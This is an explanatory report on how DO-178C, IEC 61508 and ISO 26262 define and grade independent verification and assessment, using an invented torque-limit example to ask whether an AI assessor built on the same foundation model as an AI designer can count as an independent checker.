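# Independent verification rules in DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and whether AI assessment tools can satisfy them

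## What do DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 govern, and what is an AI assessment tool?

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are safety standards that set out how to specify, write, check and document software whose failure could hurt people. DO-178C covers software in aircraft, IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. All three require someone other than the author to check the most critical work, and in some cases the checker has to come from another department or company.

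Companies have begun to use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. An AI designer is a tool that writes requirements, designs, code or tests for a safety-related system. An AI assessor is a tool that reviews, tests or judges such work. Both usually run on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used as the base for many products. An assessor that runs on the same foundation model as the designer is a same-model assessor, and it is unclear whether its approval counts as the independent check that the standards require.

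### The three standards

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, issued DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the equivalent ED-12C a month later. The standard covers software in airborne systems and equipment, and is used by makers of aircraft, engines, propellers and avionics and by their suppliers. It isn't law, but aviation authorities accept it. The US regulator's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. An applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (EASA, 2017) takes the same position and adds that any alternative must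 give an equivalent level of software safety, and that EASA must approve it for each product. So a company that wants an AI assessor to count towards compliance can either fit it within the wording of DO-178C or persuade the authority that an alternative is just as safe.

IEC 61508 is deliberately generic. Its current second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2010), applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, with a few exceptions such as medical equipment that has its own standards. Committees use it as a template for sector standards, and engineers use it directly where no sector standard exists. The examples in an overview by IEC (2022) include emergency shut-down systems, gas burner controls, crane load indicators and railway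 signalling.

IEC issues its publications as recommendations, but regulators give IEC 61508 weight. *Functional safety*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator HSE, names the British edition as the general benchmark of good practice. The standard's formal standing is weaker in the EU. The automation company Pilz points out in *Standardisation of the EN 61508 series* that the EU's Official Journal does not list it, so following it brings no "presumption of conformity" (the rule that meeting a listed standard counts as meeting the law behind it). Industry still uses it widely, and according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the software company Gofore, outside bodies such as the German TÜVs frequently assess components developed under it.

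The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1. The changes it lists include new requirements on levels of independence for "functional safety assurance activities" and a scope that clarifies the position of AI. The entry treats AI as a class of software technology, which suggests that the clarification concerns AI inside the product more than AI tools used by engineers. The 2010 edition remains in force until the new one is published.

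ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to road vehicles, and the software company Codethink describes IEC 61508 as its foundation. The current edition, from 2018, covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems, such as braking, steering, airbags and battery management, in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. Carmakers and their suppliers use it, and it is binding mostly because carmakers write it into their purchase agreements. A court hearing a product liability claim would probably also consider it as evidence of the state of the art.

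### Software levels, SILs and ASILs

Each standard has a scale that sets how strict the work must be, and each scale measures something slightly different.

DO-178C classifies software into levels A to E. The level depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to, which the aircraft's safety assessment determines. Level A corresponds to a catastrophic condition, typically the loss of the aircraft, and levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor conditions. Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. None of the levels has an associated failure rate.

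IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4), which apply to a safety function, meaning a specific protective action, and not to a piece of software. The level expresses how much the function reduces risk. In the bands given by IEC, SIL 1 covers a reduction by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, SIL 2 up to 1,000, SIL 3 up to 10,000 and SIL 4 up to 100,000. Suppose a hazard would kill one person every ten years if nothing guarded against it. A function with a risk reduction of 80 (SIL 1) lengthens the interval to 800 years, and one with a risk reduction of 2,000 (SIL 3) lengthens it to 20,000. For a function that acts only when called upon, the factor is the inverse of the probability of failure, so SIL 3 means failing at most about once in 1,000 demands.

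ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event on how severe the injuries would be (S1 to S3), how often the driving situation arises (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard combines these ratings in a table, which gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A total of 10, which requires the worst rating on all three, gives ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

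There is no official conversion between the software levels in DO-178C, the SILs in IEC 61508 and the ASILs in ISO 26262. Functions rated Level A, SIL 3 and ASIL D belong to different products and must meet different rules.

### Why software depends on checking

Engineers can estimate from experience how often hardware will wear out. Software does not wear out, but a coding error is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. IEC therefore separates random hardware failures, which come from degradation, from systematic failures, which include wrong specifications, software errors and human error. Adding a second identical computer protects against a broken chip but not against wrong code, because both computers run the same code.

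IEC 61508's safety integrity levels (SILs) have numerical failure targets, but IEC acknowledges in the standard's introduction that nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures. The standard still lets a project claim that it has reached its target failure measure if it has met all the requirements. For software, a project therefore claims the "one in 1,000" of SIL 3 by following the prescribed process, without anyone measuring it. Checks are a large part of that process, so the figure has very little support if they lack substance.

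IEC reproduces an old HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plant and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of incidents, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, so nearly two thirds of the failures were in the systems before they went into operation. Changes after commissioning caused another 20%. The sample is small (15% of 34 is about five incidents) and includes no aircraft or cars, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The large share from specification still matters for verification, because code that correctly implements a wrong specification will pass a check against it.

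### AI designers and AI assessors in 2026

Outside safety work, one product often already both writes and reviews code. For example, GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, writes code on request and reviews developers' proposed changes.

In aviation, AI tools appeal mainly because certification involves so much paperwork. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center's archive on the use of language models in certification, notes that an applicant must consider documents from EASA, EUROCAE, SAE International and several other bodies. Xcert AI, a product from a Swiss start-up, is meant to reduce this work. AVweb describes it as a system to assist engineers with certification and regulatory-compliance requirements, and reports that it was among ten finalists, out of 50 entries, in EASA's first "AI Olympics"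 in September 2026. EASA accepted only the first 50 submissions, and the top ten won a chance to present at its conference in Cologne. A place in the final does not imply approval of the tool for any certification task.

The company's chief executive, Marc-Elian Bégin, told The Air Current that the platform is an assistant and that he does not want to replace the human expert. According to the same article, about 50% of the platform's results are usable. That rate can be worthwhile for an expert who discards the rest, but it would be a poor basis for letting the tool check anything alone. It also does not measure how many of the real errors the tool misses, which is what matters for an AI assessor.

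AI designers and AI assessors are both learned tools, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data. The compilers, code analysers and test-coverage tools that safety engineers have relied on for decades instead follow rules that their developers wrote.

### A torque limit as the working example

Consider a motor that drives an actuator. Too much torque for too long is dangerous, so a safety function must cut the power when torque stays above a limit for 50 milliseconds. The requirement adds that a single reading below the limit, which sensor noise can produce, does not end the overload. The software reads the sensor every 5 milliseconds. (The example and its figures are invented.)

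An AI designer writes code that runs a timer while the readings are high but wrongly resets it to zero after one good reading. With a clean signal, the code works and cuts the power after ten high readings in a row. But if noise pulls every eighth reading below the limit during a real overload, the timer repeatedly climbs to 35 milliseconds and resets without reaching 50, so the motor stays on for as long as the overload lasts.

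Another instance of the same model then reviews the code, finds it correct and writes three tests. The first keeps the torque high for 60 milliseconds and expects the power to go off. The second keeps it high for 30 milliseconds, returns it to normal and expects the power to stay on. The third has 30 milliseconds of high readings, one low reading and 30 more milliseconds of high readings, and also expects the power to stay on. This last expectation is wrong and repeats the designer's mistake, so the faulty code passes. A second engineer reads the review and the test report, finds no problems, and signs.

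More testing of the same sort would not help. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a team needs about 3,000 demands without a failure, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The team could simulate 3,000 overloads in an afternoon, but if the simulated signals were all clean, the code would pass every one.

The same function, with the same mistake, could belong to a flight-control actuator at Level A, a joint of a heavy industrial machine at SIL 3, or the motor of an electric power steering system at ASIL D. The rules on who must check the work differ in each case.

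### The different kinds of checking

"Checking" covers several activities that the standards keep apart, and the torque error looks different from each of them.

Verification is checking, by review, analysis or test, that a piece of work meets the requirements it was made from. The timer error is a verification matter because the code contradicts a written requirement. Validation is the broader check that the finished system does what its use demands. Running the real actuator with its real, noisy sensor would be validation, and it might well expose the timer error. It could also show that 50 milliseconds is too long to protect the machine, which comparing the code with the requirement could not. IEC 61508 covers verification and validation in separate clauses. DO-178C has no validation process of its own, and its requirements come from earlier system-level work.

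Quality assurance checks whether people followed the approved plans and kept the records. DO-178C treats it as a separate process from verification, as shown by the standard's section list in FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). In the torque project, if the plan allowed the AI review, quality assurance could find no problems, because the records would show a completed review, three passed tests and a signature.

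A functional safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the other evidence, of whether functional safety has been achieved. HSE describes it as an important management process in the process industries. IEC 61508 devotes a clause to it, ISO 26262 groups it with confirmation reviews and functional safety audits as "confirmation measures", and DO-178C has no direct counterpart.

Certification is formal approval by an outside body. For aircraft, that body is the aviation authority, such as the FAA or EASA. The applicant sends the authority a specified minimum of data, including a plan, and must produce the rest on request. The authority need not look closely at all of it. Under the FAA circular, the agency may choose not to take part in the liaison process, and the applicant then satisfies that part of DO-178C by producing the data. The IEC does not certify anything itself and leaves that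 to independent certification bodies.

The second engineer's signature on the torque code is part of verification. This may be the last time before service that someone outside the design work has a reason to look at that timer. The standard and the level determine how independent of the design that person must be.

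## What does DO-178C require to be verified independently?

If the torque code from the example runs in a flight-control actuator at Level A, DO-178C requires people other than the programmer to review it and write its low-level tests. They can work on the programmer's team and report to the same manager. The standard defines who counts as independent, and the tables in Annex A list the objectives that require independence at each software level.

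### The definition

The DO-178C glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. In verification, "a person(s) other than the developer of the item being verified" must perform the activity, and a tool may achieve equivalence to the human activity. In quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action. Section 6.2.e repeats the verification rule and adds a sentence on who may write tests.

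DO-178C requires responsibilities to be separated, but not departments or companies. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, a guide to the changes between the two editions, notes that the standard places no requirements on the applicant's internal organisation. DO-248C, RTCA's companion document of explanations, is more explicit. Independence needs neither a different reporting structure nor a different company, according to the summary in *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper by the verification tool vendor LDRA. So DO-178C requires only the mildest form of organisational independence, a different person.

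The phrase "the item being verified" narrows the rule further, because the rule applies to one requirement, design or piece of code at a time. The engineer who wrote the torque requirement and the programmer who coded it may review each other's work. Only authorship disqualifies a reviewer, so the two count as independent even if they trained together and discussed the requirement.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group run jointly by RTCA and EUROCAE, has applied the same reasoning to engineering tools. *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) answers a question from industry about the independence mark on one objective in DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification. It concludes that, because the tool is the item being verified, the people who write the test cases for the tool in its operational setting should not be the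 people who developed it. This applies to the two strictest tool qualification levels. The paper is informational and has no official force.

The clause on tools reads: "A tool may be used to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity." It compares the tool with the activity rather than with a person, and it leaves the question of how to show equivalence to tool qualification. LDRA reads the clause generously and concludes that a properly qualified tool meets the independence requirement without separate personnel, though it sells such tools and so has an interest in that reading. The FAA's list of new and changed glossary terms in DO-178C omits "independence", so the definition carries over from DO-178B. RTCA issued that standard in 1992, when nobody drafting it had a reason to consider whether an AI assessor could be the other person.

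For quality assurance, independence under DO-178C also requires the authority to get problems corrected. If a quality engineer finds that nobody carried out a planned code review, for example, the engineer must be able to get it done, not just record the omission, even if the project manager would prefer to ship. The quality assurance rule has no equivalent of the verification rule's clause on tools.

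### How many objectives need independence

Annex A contains ten tables of objectives, such as "Source Code complies with low-level requirements", with a column for each software level from A to D. A filled circle means the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence. An open circle means the applicant should satisfy it, but the author of the item may do the checking. A blank means the applicant may decide whether to satisfy it. In *AC 20-115D*, the circular that recognises DO-178C, the FAA expects applicants to satisfy every objective that applies at their level and to plan activities for each one. EASA expects the same.

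Six of the ten tables contain filled circles:

| Annex A table | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-3, checks on high-level requirements | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-4, checks on the design | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-5, checks on code and integration | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-6, tests of the running software | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-7, checks on the verification itself | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
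| A-9, quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total with independence** | **30** | **18** | **5** | **2** |
| All objectives at this level | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 |

Rapita Systems, another vendor of verification tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 independent objectives for Levels A to D, exactly three more than the counts above at each level. Its totals for all objectives are the same. Rapita does not break its figures down by table, but the extra three are probably from Table A-10. That table covers certification liaison, meaning the applicant's dealings with the aviation authority, and is the only one with exactly three objectives at each level from A to D. Rapita may have counted them as independent, perhaps because the authority is an outside body.

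Annex A does not support that count, and the correct figures are 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A, B, C and D. The objectives in Table A-10 have open circles, which means they do not require independence. They concern agreeing a plan with the authority and giving it evidence, so there is no author's work for a second person to check. An applicant can meet them without the FAA's involvement, so they cannot depend on a separate person. LDRA's list of the tables with independence objectives (A-3 to A-7 and A-9) also leaves out A-10.

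DO-178C requires independence for only some verification objectives at Levels A and B, a limit that vendors often leave out. Tables A-3 to A-7 contain 43 verification objectives at Level A, and 25 of them need independence. At Level B, 13 out of 41 do. At Level C, where a failure could significantly increase the crew's workload or reduce safety margins, none do. A Level C programmer may review their own code, write all the tests and judge the results without breaking any independence rule in DO-178C, which at that level requires independence only for quality assurance.

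In practice, the clause on tools therefore affects AI assessors only at Levels A and B. At Levels C and D, the only objectives that require independence belong to quality assurance, where the clause does not apply. A project can still use an AI assessor for verification at those levels. It then has to consider whether the tool needs qualification, but not whether it is independent.

### A requirements review at Level A

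High-level requirements state what the software must do, and Table A-3 lists seven objectives for checking them. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, be compatible with the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards, be traceable to the system requirements, and specify accurate algorithms. At Level A, only three of these must be verified independently: compliance with the system requirements, accuracy and consistency, and the accuracy of algorithms. The person who wrote the requirements may check the other four.

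Under the objective on accuracy and consistency, each requirement must be accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed, according to section 6 in *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, an unofficial bilingual copy. The torque requirement may not pass. It specifies that a single reading below the limit does not end an overload, but not what happens after two low readings in a row, or whether the low reading itself counts towards the 50 milliseconds. Whoever wrote it probably knows what they meant and may not notice the gap. Another reviewer is more likely to notice, and under the definition of independence that reviewer can be the programmer who will later implement the requirement.

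DO-178C distinguishes reviews, which are qualitative assessments that may use a checklist, from analyses, which give repeatable evidence. A review therefore leaves little trace of its quality, which makes recording who did it more important. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) includes a compliance tool's status table for these seven objectives. The table lists all seven as 100% fulfilled and has columns for the number of supporting files but none for the reviewer. A project that claims independence would have to record the reviewer elsewhere.

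### A code review at Level A

The central objective for code, in Table A-5, is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to implement directly. The code must implement them accurately and completely, and must not contain undocumented functions. This objective must be verified independently at Levels A and B.

In the torque example, if the rule about 50 milliseconds and the single low reading is a low-level requirement, the timer error is the sort of fault this objective exists to find. The reviewer can be anyone except the programmer. The author of the requirement is a good candidate because they know what it was supposed to mean, although they may too readily assume the code does what they intended.

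Level A also requires independent checks that the code matches the software architecture and that it is accurate and consistent. The accuracy and consistency check covers issues such as arithmetic overflow, uninitialised variables, excessive memory use and worst-case execution time. Both objectives still apply at Level B, but the programmer may do the checking. So a Level B programmer needs a colleague to confirm that the timer follows the requirement, but can check for timer overflow alone.

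### Tests and coverage at Level A

The testing rules depend on the kind of requirement a test is based on. Under section 6.2.e, the person who created a set of test cases from low-level requirements should not be the person who wrote the code from those requirements. The Chinese translation in the unofficial copy reverses this rule (the two "should not be different"), so readers of that copy should rely on the English text.

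This rule supports the two objectives in Table A-6 that need independence at Level A: that the executable code complies with the low-level requirements, and that it is robust against abnormal inputs. Only the compliance objective needs independence at Level B. The corresponding objectives for high-level requirements do not need independence at any level, so even at Level A programmers may write high-level tests for their own code. According to LDRA's summary of DO-248C, this is because several people usually develop the high-level requirements together. That explanation makes sense if the programmer was one of those people, but it is weaker if the programmer received the finished requirements and misread them.

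At Level A, DO-178C requires independence for all nine objectives in Table A-7, including those on whether the test procedures and results are correct and whether the tests cover every requirement. The item being verified here is the test, so the reviewer must be someone other than the test's author. On the wording alone, a programmer could review tests that a colleague wrote for the programmer's code. Two engineers who swap roles could therefore meet all of the verification rules at Level A, with a third person for quality assurance.

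The torque code shows how important it is to review the tests. DO-178C recommends running time-dependent functions through many iterations, and the test with a low reading between two 30-millisecond overloads does this, but its expected result is wrong. A reviewer will find the mistake by comparing the expected result with the requirement, but not by checking only whether the test passed.

Coverage analysis would not find it either. Table A-7 requires Level A projects to show modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must exercise every outcome of every decision in the code and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The faulty code makes two simple decisions: whether the reading is above the limit, and whether the timer has reached 50 milliseconds. A 60-millisecond overload and a 30-millisecond overload that returns to normal are enough to give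 it 100% MC/DC. An independent analyst would correctly confirm that figure, because MC/DC covers only the code that exists, and the part that should tolerate a low reading is missing.

### What changed from DO-178B

DO-178B required independence for 25 objectives at Level A, 14 at Level B, and two each at Levels C and D. DO-178C kept the same definition of independence but required it for more objectives at every level except D. Pothon explains where the additional objectives came from.

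Compilers sometimes generate machine code that does not correspond directly to anything in the source code. DO-178B required extra verification of this code in its text but did not list the requirement in its tables. DO-178C lists it in Table A-7 as an objective that applies only at Level A. At Levels A and B, two more objectives require independent checks for parameter data item files, which hold settings that a company can change without changing the program. If the torque limit and the 50 milliseconds were in such a file, someone other than its creator would have to check it, and another independent reviewer would have to confirm that this check was done properly.

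The remaining increase is in quality assurance. DO-178C adds an objective on the planning documents and splits an existing one into two, adding two objectives at Levels A, B and C. It also extends to Level C an objective on whether the project met the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. These changes raise the Level C count from two to five. Quality assurance staff do not have to perform the final conformity review themselves. They only have to obtain assurance that someone carried out this review, which confirms that the software and its records are complete.

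According to Pothon, the committee wanted to update the standard "without raising the bar", and the increase in numbers mostly fits that aim. Several of the objectives were already in the text of DO-178B, and the rules on parameter files replaced requirements that authorities had been setting project by project. The committee also copied the independence rule from the glossary into section 6.2 because it thought the verification chapter had not made the rule clear enough.

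### What DO-248C adds

Discussion Paper 19 in DO-248C covers independence, with a figure and a table that interpret it for individual verification objectives. It confirms that one company can do everything and explains that independence is meant to keep a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. The glossary is less specific and refers only to objective evaluation. According to LDRA's summary, independence can be achieved by using different personnel or different tools from those used in development. The summary does not define how different the tools must be, which matters for a project whose AI designer and AI assessor run on the same foundation model.

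Pothon classes all of DO-248C, including Discussion Paper 19, as supporting information, which helps readers understand DO-178C but is not part of the guidance applicants follow. An applicant can cite the paper in support of an arrangement, but it does not bind a certification authority that disagrees.

CAST-26, an older paper on verification independence to which Rapita refers readers, has even less weight. It comes from the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators. FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* describes the group's papers as neither policy nor guidance. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed its links to the papers.

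Applicants settle doubtful cases with the certification authority. LDRA advises them to confirm the authority's expectations on independence early, describe the separation of responsibilities in the software development plan, and keep evidence that each reviewer or tester took no part in developing the item. For the torque code, the applicant would have to record who wrote the requirement, the code and the tests, and who checked each of them. Because the project uses an AI designer and an AI assessor, the applicant must also decide whom to name for the work they did.

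## How do IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 grade the independence of assessors?

DO-178C requires independence for individual verification objectives, and a different person is enough to provide it. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require it mainly for the broader judgement of whether the product is safe, and both demand more separation between assessor and developers as the risk rises. At the top levels, the assessor must come from another department or organisation. Neither standard sets a minimum separation for ordinary code review, so a SIL 3 project may have an assessor from a separate organisation and a code reviewer from the programmer's own team.

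### Independent person, department and organisation

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three degrees of independence. An independent person takes no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation has management and other resources separate from those of the responsible organisations.

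Each definition applies to a specific phase of the safety lifecycle, which runs from the first concept of a system to its decommissioning. An engineer who helped with the hazard analysis can still count as an independent person when the software is assessed, provided they did not work on the software. DO-178C applies independence even more narrowly, to a single requirement or piece of code.

An independent organisation need not be another company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence...* reproduces an explanation by IEC, which refers to a note in Part 1. Under that note, a company may use an internal unit as its independent organisation if the unit is skilled in risk assessment and separate from the main development in management and resources. A small company may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person, for example if all its employees worked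 on the product.

These three definitions concern the assessor's position relative to the developers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on assurance for software written by AI agents, notes that IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. IEC 61508's wording about management and resources covers managerial independence and much of financial independence. None of the definitions covers the assessor's methods or tools, so two departments that use the same ones are still independent of each other.

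### Minimum independence by consequence and by SIL

Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1 sets the minimum independence of assessors in two tables. The first is based on the consequence of a failure and covers phases that concern the whole system, such as hazard analysis, overall requirements, installation, validation and operation. The second is based on the safety integrity level (SIL) and covers the development of the electronic system and its software. Consequences are useful early on because nobody can assign a SIL before the hazard analysis.

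IEC (1997), in a late draft of Part 1, gives typical meanings for consequences A to D but expects each sector to define its own categories. The minimum levels in the two tables follow the same pattern:

| Consequence of a failure | SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person or independent department, depending on the project |
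| C: several deaths | 3 | Independent department or independent organisation, depending on the project |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

Consequence classes and SILs share rows here only because they require the same minimum level of independence. A hazard with consequence B does not automatically lead to SIL 2, because the SIL also depends on how often the hazard arises and what other protection exists.

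The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks the minimum level of independence with an X and insufficient levels with a Y. At SIL 4, "independent person" and "independent department" each have a Y, and "independent organisation" has an X. At SIL 1, "independent person" has an X and the other two have a dash, meaning the standard makes no recommendation for or against them.

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the minimum level of independence depends on which of two codes, X1 or X2, applies to the project. At SIL 2, the minimum is an independent person under X1 and an independent department under X2. At SIL 3, it is an independent department under X1 and an independent organisation under X2, while an independent person is marked Y.

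In the 1997 draft, five factors favour X2 over X1: little previous experience with a similar design, greater complexity, a more novel design, more novel technology, and a lack of standardised design features. Where no sector standard settles the choice, the company should record its reasons. A manufacturer on its tenth version of a SIL 2 pump controller could reasonably choose X1 and appoint an independent person. For its first controller, on an unfamiliar processor, X2 and an independent department would be easier to defend.

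Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by a supplier of control systems that also sells assessments, is less strict. It allows an independent department to assess a SIL 3 function but describes an independent organisation as preferable, which makes X2 an optional improvement. Under the rule in the draft, a company that meets the conditions for X2 must use an independent organisation, even though the table also lists a department.

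The tables still allow some exceptions. The 1997 draft uses "highly recommended" where the 2010 edition has X, and "not recommended" where it has Y, and lets a company depart from either if it explains why. Sector standards can also set their own levels. But a company can't reduce the requirement by averaging across functions. If one system carries out a SIL 3 function and four SIL 1 functions, its assessor must meet the independence requirement for SIL 3.

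Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains these rising levels as protection against self-confirmation bias. According to the article, peer review and separate roles inside the company may be enough at lower SILs, but an arrangement that is acceptable at SIL 2 is not automatically acceptable at SIL 3. Many companies notice this only after the assessors have joined the project team. Intertek offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above, so it has a commercial interest in the stricter option. At SIL 3, an independent department is still acceptable whenever X1 applies.

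### What the assessor examines under IEC 61508

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) quotes the 2010 IEC 61508 definitions of functional safety assessment, functional safety audit, verification and validation. Only the definition of an audit, which examines whether the project's procedures are suitable and whether people follow them, includes the word "independent". The requirement for independent assessment therefore comes from the tables in clause 8.

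Validation shows that the finished system meets its safety requirements. An assessor also considers whether those requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient, and how well the project prevented and detected errors. For the torque function, the assessor could ask what should happen after two low readings in a row, which the written requirement leaves open. Under the 1997 draft, the assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information. At the end they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

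Assessors may only sample the evidence, even when their scope is wide. Lundteigen (2026), in lecture notes for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the assessment as an independent review, often carried out by an outside company, in which assessors interview staff and spot-check primary documents such as the safety management plan, the hazard studies and the safety requirements. One or two people typically need a few days to prepare and one or two days for the visit, which would leave little time for checking individual lines of code. Her examples come mainly from the process industry, where plants often use devices that are already certified, so assessing newly written software could take much longer.

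The assessor also depends on evidence that other people produced. According to the 61508 Association, an assessment almost always relies on evidence from audits, and the assessor must examine the validation results. A completely separate organisation can therefore base its judgement on tests that the design team wrote.

IEC 61508 is much less specific about the independence of those who do the verification. The 1997 draft covers it only in a note, which says that the degree of independence "will depend upon a number of factors", such as the project's size and complexity and the novelty of the design and technology, and that sector standards may specify it. The draft has no table for it and sets no minimum by SIL. The project has to write a verification plan and follow it, but the plan could let programmers review their own work. At Level B, by contrast, DO-178C requires someone other than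 the programmer to confirm that the code meets its low-level requirements.

The 61508 Association noted in 2019 that two simpler sector standards for machinery, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, did not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. It added that managers still had to show due diligence, so some equivalent monitoring and review would be necessary.

### The confirmation measures in ISO 26262

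ISO 26262 places its independence rules in Part 2, on safety management, and applies them to three confirmation measures.

A confirmation review examines one important document, such as the hazard analysis, the safety plan or the safety case (the argument and evidence that the vehicle system is safe). 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese article on electric parking brakes that ChatGPT translated into English, explains that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added detail on the reviewer's task. The reviewer checks whether the document is correct, complete, consistent and adequate against the standard's corresponding requirements, so a well-formatted safety case with a missing argument should fail.

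A functional safety audit examines the process. The auditor compares the work done with the safety plan, checks that the required documents exist, and evaluates the reasons for any changed or omitted activities.

A functional safety assessment covers the documents and the process, and also considers whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. According to 42how, reviews and audits establish whether the project developed its safety measures as ISO 26262 requires, while the assessment considers whether those measures achieve functional safety. The assessment uses the results of the reviews and audits, and a simple project may combine all three.

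The project has to plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out progressively, and finish it before releasing the product for production, so an assessor has the chance to influence the design. Confirmation reviews can begin as soon as the relevant document is ready.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, explains how a supplier shows compliance with ISO 26262. The supplier needs evidence beyond verbal assurances, an accepted safety case and, at the higher ASILs, an assessment by someone with the required degree of independence.

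### Levels I0 to I3

ISO 26262 grades that independence from I0 to I3. At I0, the company should carry out the confirmation measure, and if it does, someone other than the person responsible for the work must do it. At I1, the measure becomes mandatory, again with a different person. I2 requires someone from a different team who does not report to the same direct superior. I3 requires someone from a different department or organisation that is independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority. (The English version of the 42how article has "publishing rights" for release authority, the power to approve the work for release.)

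If an engineer writes the safety case for an electric power steering system, a colleague on the same team could review it at I1. At I2, the reviewer could be an engineer from the braking team who reports to a different manager. At I3, the reviewer could work in a central safety department with its own head and budget, so the steering manager could not overrule the reviewer or withhold money for the review. An outside firm would also qualify, but I3 does not require one.

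The level depends on the ASIL and on the object of the check:

- The confirmation review of the hazard analysis requires I3 at every ASIL. A mistake there could give the function too low an ASIL and so weaken every later check.
- The review of the safety case requires I1 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D.
- The review of the integration and test strategy, which sets out how the team will test the assembled system, requires I1 at ASIL B and I2 at both ASIL C and ASIL D.
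- The functional safety assessment has no requirement at ASIL A. It requires I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D.

ASIL D therefore does not always require I3. For example, the reviewer of the test strategy may belong to the same department as its author if they have different direct superiors.

A company can deviate from these levels, but documenting its reasons is not enough. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a project must meet each requirement unless a permitted adjustment of its safety activities shows that the requirement does not apply, or someone has evaluated the reasons for non-compliance in accordance with the standard.

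ISO 26262's independence levels, I0 to I3, do not cover verification. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared ISO 26262 with DO-254, aviation's standard for electronic hardware, and found that ISO 26262 requires independence only for confirmation measures. Partly for this reason, the paper judged the automotive process weaker on verification. It found that ISO 26262 does provide the independence DO-254 requires for process assurance, where confirmation measures apply. The comparison concerns hardware and predates the 2018 second edition of ISO 26262, but that edition also attaches its independence levels to confirmation measures.

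### The torque function at SIL 3

Suppose the torque code controls a joint in a heavy industrial machine, a failure could kill one operator, and the company follows IEC 61508 directly. One death is consequence B, so an independent person or an independent department may assess the hazard analysis. The function is SIL 3, however, so an independent person is not enough for the software. Its assessor must come from an independent department or an independent organisation, even though the machine and the hazard are the same.

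Whether a company needs an independent department or an independent organisation depends on the project. The function here is only a timer and a comparison, so a company that has already built several torque limiters has a good case for a department. The AI designer complicates that case because "novelty of technology" is one of the factors that favour an independent organisation, and the 1997 draft does not specify whether it includes the tools engineers use or only the technology in the product. A company that chooses a department should address this question in its written reasons, because an assessor could fairly raise it.

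The second engineer's signature on the review and the test report does not meet this requirement because it is part of verification, for which IEC 61508 leaves the degree of independence to the plan or a sector standard. The assessment is a separate, additional step in which the assessor examines all the evidence, including the AI review, the three passed tests and the signature.

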